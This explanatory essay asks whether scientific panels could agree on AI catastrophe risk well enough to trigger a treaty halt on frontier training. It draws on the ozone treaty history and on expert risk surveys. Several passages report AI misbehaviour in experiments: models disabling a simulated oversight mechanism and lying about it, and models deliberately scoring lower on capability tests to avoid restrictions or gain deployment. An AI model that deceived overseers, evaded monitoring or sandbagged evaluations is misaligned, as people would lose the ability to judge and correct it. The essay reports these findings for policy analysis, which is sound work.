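# Can scientific panels agree on AI catastrophe risks well enough to trigger a halt?

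## What a halt trigger would ask of a scientific panel

An assessment panel is a standing group of experts that reviews published evidence for governments but does not make rules. Governments have set up such panels on radiation, climate, biodiversity and, since 2025, artificial intelligence. A halt trigger is a finding or event that, under a prior agreement, requires a stop to frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some advocates of an international AI treaty would combine the two by having states promise now to stop training once a body of experts judges that the time has come. No such treaty is in force.

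*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual design of these panels to 1955, when the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Thirty-one states nominate its experts, who evaluate sources of radiation, exposures and effects. The committee sets no standards, but other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to write safety rules. The paper credits this separation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension, but notes that a panel without powers depends on others to act. Governments are more closely involved in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. All 195 participating governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in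 the result but slows the work and brings negotiation into a scientific text.

A halt trigger would make a panel's assessment more like a ruling. A regulator can consider costs and benefits alongside the radiation committee's findings before deciding what to do. Under a halt trigger, the panel's finding would itself have legal consequences, and every member would know that while drafting it.

### How a finding could start a halt

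*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, gives the plainest version of a halt trigger. The treaty's signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The proposal leaves the definition of "too close" to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a more detailed version, in which oversight would begin for any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. The institutes would then audit the model, the developer's information security and its management, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

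A treaty that relied on an assessment panel to trigger a halt would work roughly as follows. The treaty enters into force with its halt clause inactive, and training continues as before. The panel reviews the evidence on a fixed schedule or when a party asks. It reports in the form the treaty specifies, which might be an agreed sentence, a vote, a probability or a measurement compared with a fixed threshold. If the report meets the treaty's condition, the clause takes effect immediately or after the parties confirm it, and each state orders the developers on its territory to stop training.

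Parts of this have precedents. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, treaties that set general duties and leave the specifics to later protocols. Governments dealt with the ozone layer this way, adopting a convention in 1985 and the binding limits of the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a simpler case. Analysts grade food insecurity in vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, and passing level 2 can lead to an intervention. Nobody has yet set an equivalent threshold for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the gaps in the evidence the difficulty of judging when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify compulsory measures.

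Some proposals need no trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, offers draft terms for governments that already recognise the danger of superintelligence and want to prevent anyone from building it. The dormant clause suits governments that are worried but not yet willing to accept the losses that stopping would bring, so whether they halt depends almost entirely on the panel's finding.

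### Four questions inside one

A panel that has to say whether AI has become too dangerous must answer four questions at once: what people have observed, what mechanism could lead to harm, how probable that harm is, and whether training should stop.

Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Forty experts could read the logs and agree that this happened.

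Their agreement would not settle the question of mechanism. For that they need a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a given harm. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system can undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity. From the same logs of the experiment, one panel member may see an early form of the propensity, while another may see a model following a badly worded instruction, since "at all costs" is more or less an invitation to cut corners. Scholefield and colleagues pass on a similar caution from the researcher Luca Righetti about tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different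 from helping a novice make a weapon.

Members who accept the same threat model can still assign it very different probabilities. If all three conditions must hold, a member who gives each an even chance, assuming the ones before it hold, arrives at one in eight, while a member who gives each one chance in ten arrives at one in a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, but real opinion also varies widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. The disagreement comes from different expectations about the same three conditions: future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

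Evidence alone cannot settle whether to halt. Two panel members who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred may vote differently because one cares more about the medicines and economic growth that a halt would delay, or doubts that the halt would hold. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds a similar problem in deciding when a halt should end. One option is to base that decision on an expert council's estimate of how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke notes that a state might reject the council's answer because it weighs mass unemployment against rogue AI differently, or because the signatories together are more or less cautious than the council. Governments that foresee this would regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

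### Accepting a text and believing it

The treaty would also have to define agreement. Consensus means that no member opposes a text strongly enough to block it. Unanimity is stricter and requires every member to vote yes. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, often two thirds. A dissent note records some members' disagreement with a finding while letting the finding stand. On a panel of forty, unanimity requires forty yes votes and a two-thirds rule requires 27. Consensus has no set number, so ten convinced members can get a sentence adopted if the other thirty are willing to accept it.

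A group can therefore accept a text that many of its members do not believe. The disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of forty experts, describes the contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. The report by Bengio and colleagues goes further, stating that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any individual writer or adviser. This is a reasonable way to survey a large field, where a specialist in child safety may accept a paragraph on loss of control because they trust their colleagues, but it is a weaker basis for a halt. A government that has to shut down its own companies' training runs will want to know how many of the forty think the danger is real, and a consensus text does not include that number.

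The effect of disagreement also depends on whether the panel must agree that training is dangerous or that it is safe. Righetti, as Scholefield and colleagues read him, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, think developers should have to supply affirmative evidence that a model is safe. On a panel that works by consensus, one stubborn member can block either finding, which would let training continue if the treaty requires a finding of danger and keep it stopped if the treaty requires a finding of safety.

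### Three senses of "unobservable"

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Other hazards can also lack past cases, but engineers can estimate a new reactor design's chance of failure from the records of its pumps and valves. AI systems have few components with such records.

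An AI catastrophe may happen only once. If people permanently lose control of AI, they will have no second case to learn from, and a trigger that waits for that event is useless. People would also learn little from a successful halt, because no catastrophe would follow whether or not the danger had been real. A panel therefore could not build up a record of good and bad calls as weather forecasters do. Smaller failures recur and can be counted, but experts disagree about how closely they resemble a catastrophe.

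The remaining sense concerns precursors, the warning signs that would come before a catastrophe. Some may be hidden because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues reproduce written reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model about whether a task might be a test and whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A panel relying on such scores would underestimate the system's capabilities. Other precursors are visible only to the developer. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

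A treaty could address only some of these obstacles. It could fund tests that are harder to game and require developers to open their records to the panel, but it could not provide a history of catastrophes to learn from or a chance to try again after the first one.

### False alarms, missed alarms and the evidence dilemma

A halt trigger can fire when the danger is not real (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is (a missed alarm). A false alarm sacrifices the benefits of the halted work and probably some of the panel's future credibility. A missed alarm could mean losing everything the treaty was meant to protect. With evidence of a given quality, any rule that makes the trigger harder to fire, such as requiring a larger majority or a higher standard of proof, reduces false alarms but increases missed ones.

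Governments need evidence to act, but clear evidence may come too late, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel emphasizes the risk of acting too late, which the gap between its own reports illustrates. It published its first report in July 2026, and the next annual one is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two reports. The panel is to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues in the meantime.

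### Where opinion divides

Pessimists expect such a panel to deadlock because its members would disagree about threat models as well as data. Others expect it to reach a diluted finding, and Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the United Nations panel for having already smoothed over its disagreements. A more hopeful view is that experts can agree if governments ask them narrower questions, such as whether models can now carry out a particular dangerous task. Another camp would stop seeking agreement and have the panel publish its votes, or probabilities obtained through expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. Still others favour threshold-based reporting, in which the panel states only whether a measure or probability has crossed a line fixed in advance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance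 Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a working group of the new panel propose possible thresholds for capabilities and risk.

The choice among these ways of reporting depends largely on which would lead to the least harmful mistakes and whether governments would act on a report from an openly divided panel.

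## How ozone science led to agreement, and what was measured first

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Short histories usually place the measurement of ozone loss before the agreement. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), for example, goes from a May 1985 paper, which revealed a hole in the ozone layer and attributed it to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), to the signing in September 1987. If agreement always requires measurement first, a panel on AI has poor prospects, because nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens.

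The dates support only part of this account. Governments agreed to the first limits while scientists still disputed what had caused the ozone hole, then agreed to end CFC production after scientists had measured the ozone loss and its cause.

### The reaction proposed in 1974

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and do not burn, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were putting them into spray cans and refrigerators around the world. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what became of them afterwards. Other researchers had already found two of the compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts that roughly matched everything industry had ever produced. Rain did not wash them out and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere did not break them down, so they would slowly drift upwards. Molina and Rowland worked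 out what would happen next:

1. At a height of 20 to 40 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) from the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The net effect of steps 2 and 3 is O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Methane can interrupt the cycle by turning chlorine into hydrogen chloride (Cl + CH₄ → HCl + CH₃), but hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water, can release the chlorine again (OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl). The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine compounds sink back into the lower atmosphere.

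Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland had measured how strongly the two CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, and they took the reaction rates from other laboratories. They calculated the rest, estimating that the molecules would survive for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations would climb to between 10 and 30 times the level at the time even if emissions stopped growing. They warned that any effect on ozone would probably keep getting worse for some time after people first observed it. They also admitted that they knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere, and such reactions later turned out to explain the ozone hole.

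### Shifting forecasts

The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, published four forecasts of the eventual ozone loss. Its forecast was 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, with half of the 16.5% expected within thirty years (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The next two were 5 to 9% in March 1982 and 2 to 4% in February 1984, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The forecasts changed because modellers kept correcting the reaction rates and adding other gases, but none of these revisions overturned the basic chlorine reaction.

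Experts could also disagree about how far to trust the same forecast. Britain's Department of the Environment published a report at almost the same time as the Academy's second one, and the magazine Physics Today compared them. Both groups used essentially the same data and agreed about the mechanism and the calculated ozone loss, 16.5%. The American panel gave three chances in four that the loss would fall between 9% and 24%. The British panel thought the models were too unreliable for anyone to quantify the uncertainty, which it suspected had grown since 1976. Harold Schiff, who headed the American panel, answered that his group had some newer data and that the British had concentrated on the models' relatively few shortcomings.

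Scientists' agreement on the chemistry did not lead governments to agree on what to do. The Academy's 1976 report supported Molina and Rowland but advised postponing regulation, according to NJIT. American agencies proposed phasing out CFC aerosols the following month anyway, and a ban followed in October 1978. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* describes most European countries and Japan as more cautious.

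Forecasts of ozone loss were at their lowest when the actual loss was discovered. In October 1984, eight months after the estimate of 2 to 4%, a British team led by Joe Farman found that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared during the southern spring. If a treaty had tied its controls to a forecast loss of 10%, they would have taken effect in 1979 and lapsed in 1982, two years before the discovery.

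### What governments knew when they signed

| Date | What governments did | What scientists reported or measured |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Adopted the Vienna Convention, without limits on CFCs | |
| May 1985 | | Farman's team published its finding of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| December 1986 | Opened formal talks on a protocol | |
| April 1987 | | Modellers compared forecasts for the negotiators |
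| August–September 1987 | | Aircraft measured chlorine monoxide and ozone over Antarctica |
| 16 September 1987 | Signed the Montreal Protocol | |
| October 1987 | | The Antarctic expedition named chlorine as the main cause |
| March 1988 | | The Ozone Trends Panel reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Agreed in London to phase out CFCs | |

The Vienna Convention committed governments to do research and share information. At the end of the conference, the United States and its allies won a resolution asking the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed it, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on a history by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. The resolution came two months before Farman's paper, so the ozone hole cannot explain the target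 date, though the alarm it caused may well have helped the talks succeed.

The negotiators turned to models for scientific advice on specific limits. In April 1987, seven experts met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare results from five models that had run the same control options. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) reported that the models broadly agreed. If countries froze only CFC-11 and CFC-12, and some did not comply, the models predicted ozone losses of 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050. With a true worldwide freeze that also covered CFC-113 and two halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers), the predicted loss fell below 2%. The largest uncertainty was how much of each chemical people would go on releasing.

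The experts cautioned against reading too much into this agreement. The models treated the chemistry in similar ways, so a single mistake could shift all their predictions together, and nobody had adequately validated any of them against the real atmosphere. The same caution would apply to AI experts whose estimates agree because they all start from the same threat model. The summary of the Würzburg report warns that unexplained changes may occur and suggests that the treaty provide for a prompt response, but it does not discuss the Antarctic hole.

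Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the science was still speculative during the negotiations. Measurements had shown neither the loss that theory predicted over the middle latitudes nor any of the predicted harm. He had taken part and wanted a strong treaty, so he had some reason to stress how bold it was, but the modellers' caveats support his account.

Scientists were still investigating the cause of the ozone hole when diplomats signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September. Some attributed the hole to chlorine, while others suspected changing winds or the solar cycle. To test these explanations, an expedition flew a high-altitude NASA research plane from Punta Arenas in southern Chile over Antarctica to measure chlorine monoxide and ozone. In August the plane found large amounts of chlorine monoxide where ozone was still mostly intact. By mid-September ozone had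 fallen steeply in the same region, and it dipped wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even over short distances. Winds alone could not easily produce that pattern. One of the clearest sets of readings came from the flight on the day of the signing.

The expedition's findings, which became public only after the signing, showed that earlier models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar winter. These reactions convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns. Scientists had correctly understood for thirteen years that chlorine destroys ozone, but they had missed the process that made it most destructive.

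In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined ground station and satellite records, announced ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT. Earlier that month the chairman of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had refused three senators' request to stop making them. Within weeks of the refusal, the company said it would stop.

### Which limits rested on models and which on measured loss

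The 1987 limits were based on the chlorine theory and the models, with the ozone hole as a warning that nobody had yet explained. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) describes the limits as precautionary. Under the original *Article 2*, as published by UNEP, consumption of five CFCs would first return to its 1986 level, then fall to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Halon consumption would only be frozen, starting about three years after the treaty entered into force. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

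The draft of April 1987 included two bracketed options for handling later disagreement over the deeper cuts. A cut would apply only if two-thirds of the parties later confirmed it, or it would apply unless two-thirds decided against it. The final treaty used the second option for the 50% cut and made the cut harder to cancel by requiring the opposing two-thirds to account for at least two-thirds of consumption as well. The cut would therefore go ahead if the parties later disagreed about the evidence. Negotiators of a halt agreement would have to choose between the same two defaults.

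By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, the evidence was much stronger. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists two new international assessments between the signing of the Protocol and the London meeting, and none between 1985 and the signing. The parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the original CFCs by 2000. They also adopted an amendment (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990) that required an end to the production and consumption of other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and of the solvent methyl chloroform by 2005, with allowances for developing countries. The amended preamble refers to ozone depletion as a "scientifically established problem", while the 1987 version stated only that emissions *can* deplete ozone in a way *likely* to cause harm.

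Substitutes and funding probably contributed to the tighter limits, along with better measurements. A 1989 WMO assessment describes a study, sponsored by fifteen CFC producers, of whether the alternatives were safe and environmentally acceptable. The London amendment also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Because the better evidence, substitutes and funding arrived within about two years of one another, we cannot tell from this history how much each contributed.

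### The panels advise and the parties decide

The Protocol made scientific review routine. UNEP's text of *Article 6* requires the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) to review the Protocol's limits at least every four years from 1990. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they will study. The panels report their conclusions within a year. UNEP's *Assessment Panels* describes the first four panels, which covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties later merged the technology and economics panels.

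A panel's conclusions do not change any limit. Under the terms of reference that UNEP published for the first review, a working group of the parties, not the experts, merged the four reports and prepared the combined recommendations.

The parties can then use Article 2(9), the adjustment procedure, to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. A proposal must circulate at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must make every effort to reach consensus before they can vote. Under the original wording, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large users could block a change that most states wanted.

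The London amendment removed the consumption test. In UNEP's current text of *Article 2*, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority overall, a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5, and a majority of the other parties. If 100 of those developing countries and 50 other parties voted, for example, 100 votes would meet the two-thirds requirement. But if all 100 votes came from the developing countries, the adjustment would still fail, because at least 26 of the other 50 parties would also need to agree.

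An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. The parties can add new chemicals only through an amendment, which binds the states that ratify it. At their seventh meeting, the parties used an adjustment to change one figure in the limit on HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that also harm ozone, from 3.1 to 2.8. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cites the panels' assessments as the basis for the decision, but the parties adopted it.

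Unlike a halt trigger, this procedure gives experts influence without giving their report legal force, so a panel can publish an uncertain or divided assessment without deciding the outcome. A halt that the parties had to confirm would be closer to the ozone model, but it would also let governments refuse.

The other difference is speed, since an adjustment normally needs at least a year from proposal to effect. In that time, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become roughly three to eight times as long, at the doubling rate that the United Nations panel on AI cites. The Protocol allows extraordinary meetings if a third of the parties support a request within six months. This pace may suit a chemical that takes decades to accumulate, but it would be slow for a training run that lasts a few months.

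### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ozone science had several advantages that research on AI catastrophe lacks. The amount of ozone in the atmosphere is a physical quantity, and stations in different countries could measure it with similar instruments and compare the results with older records. AI researchers have no agreed unit for how close a system is to escaping human control.

Most atmospheric scientists also accepted one mechanism. They argued about reaction rates and the size of the eventual ozone loss, but laboratories could check each step of the chlorine cycle separately. Velasco and colleagues write that there is not yet a scientific consensus even on what AI is or what effects it can have. There is also no established rate at which a given AI capability leads to a loss of control.

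The ozone hole also reopened each southern spring, so researchers who disagreed about its cause could predict what they would find, send an aircraft and compare their predictions with the readings. They could not test predictions about an irreversible AI catastrophe by observing it repeatedly.

Substitutes made the ozone decision easier, and AI may not have them. People wanted refrigeration and insulation, which other chemicals could provide, and the damage to ozone was a side effect. With frontier AI, the general capability that makes a model valuable may also make it dangerous. A developer that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, but no product would fully replace the more capable model it had given up.

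Benedick adds that negotiators also had the advantage of a clear idea of the consequences. If the theory was right, the whole world would suffer severe harm within decades. AI experts disagree about how severe the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

Even so, the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Ozone is hard to measure because it makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere and varies by day, season and place. Farman's team at first suspected a fault in its instruments and delayed publication. The accepted mechanism was incomplete, and models that relied on it failed to predict the most severe loss on record. Scientists' first measurements were of CFCs in the air and the behaviour of chlorine in the laboratory. AI researchers are in a partly similar position. They can measure the computation that goes into a model and observe how it behaves in experiments, but the harm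 itself is still a forecast. The ozone case shows that governments can act on such a forecast.

Governments' first action was limited. Before the cause of the ozone hole was settled, they accepted a freeze and a 50% cut spread over about a decade, with a provision that let them cancel the deeper cut by vote. They agreed to a complete phase-out only after the measurements of 1987 and 1988. Advocates of an AI halt trigger want a measure closer in severity to the phase-out, but they would have to win agreement with evidence more like what governments had before the signing, and without the laboratory chemistry that made the ozone forecasts credible.

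## The view that experts would deadlock over AI catastrophe

AI researchers have no shared theory of how a catastrophe would happen that is comparable to the chlorine theory of ozone loss, and pessimists conclude that a panel could not agree that a catastrophe was near. In the strongest version of their argument, a panel chosen to represent the field must include both people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity and people who think it cannot. Discussion would not bring them together, because the best-informed members on each side already know the other side's arguments. A few more years of evidence would not help much either, since each side can fit most results into what it already believes. If the panel works by consensus, a few convinced sceptics could block a finding of danger indefinitely.

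*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses at "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. They range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain their disagreement. But people who volunteer such numbers in public are not a representative sample of the field, and surveys give a better idea of the views a panel would include.

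### What experts estimate

One of the largest recent exercises is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts estimated about a 20% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause harm on that scale if nobody took further measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if practical, cost-effective safeguards were adopted.

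The experts behind those averages disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" the disagreement. The experts also differed over which risks concerned them most. When each picked three, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

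The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a far larger disaster in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance this century at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

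A median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. According to a summary posted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the project's early results showed that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed.

The institute had found a similar divide in 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters worked on the questions from June to October. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recall in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although participants had incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate. A larger survey, which the AI Impacts project ran in 2023,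 found that AI researchers were also divided. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with practical safeguards |
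| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same experts | The same outcome by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Tournament forecasters, 2022 | The same outcome by 2100 | Median 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) |

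The gap between 21.5% and 1% by 2030 reflects more than disagreement. The LEAP experts were judging an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is hundreds of times deadlier than one that kills a million. A few very high answers also pull up a mean but hardly affect a median. The Delphi volunteers may already have been unusually worried, and they rated only risks in their own areas. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions, although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have met the threshold. A panel would need to agree on one definition before it could measure how much its members disagreed.

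### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the 2022 tournament thought the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for AI risk, while others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested both explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant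 for 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and, every two weeks, held a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned outside specialists in AI risk.

The forecasters estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but half of the six who lowered their estimates cited the policy response to AI, and GPT-4 had just prompted a surge of public and official interest. The two groups still did not overlap at the end, when the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Misunderstanding does not seem to have caused the disagreement, since in a closing survey each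 side described the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the questions that would bring the sides closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

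| If testers reach that conclusion by 2030 | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they will | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | 0.1% | 22.8% |

A positive result would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold but still leave the two sides 24 percentage points apart. Even if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would not rise much further, reaching only 1.3%. If a treaty required a panel to agree that the chance of existential catastrophe this century exceeded 5% before triggering a halt, a few such sceptics on the panel might prevent one even after both disasters.

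A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a greater chance would already push today's estimate above 0.1%. So sceptics expect to remain sceptics partly because consistent reasoning requires it, though surprising evidence can still change their minds.

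The harder problem for a panel is that each side trusted mainly people in its own camp. For the concerned group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried.

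This carries over only partly to an official panel. The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, which left out the people in the middle whom a representative panel would include. Twenty-two people are also too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably. Nobody asked them to draft a joint finding, so they had no particular reason to compromise. Keeping one's views after working with opponents is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects between scholars more generally, reports that about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none and most of the rest said it was complicated.

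### Tools, agents and what laboratory results mean

Field's survey suggests a different explanation, which is that many AI experts have barely encountered the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the responses came from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents tended to hold one of two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

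The second view relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions.

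He suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That could be true of machine-learning researchers in general, and briefing a panel's members might help. But unfamiliarity does not explain the scepticism in the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain instrumental convergence and barely changed their views.

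The survey also shows that broad agreement with a statement may resolve little. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

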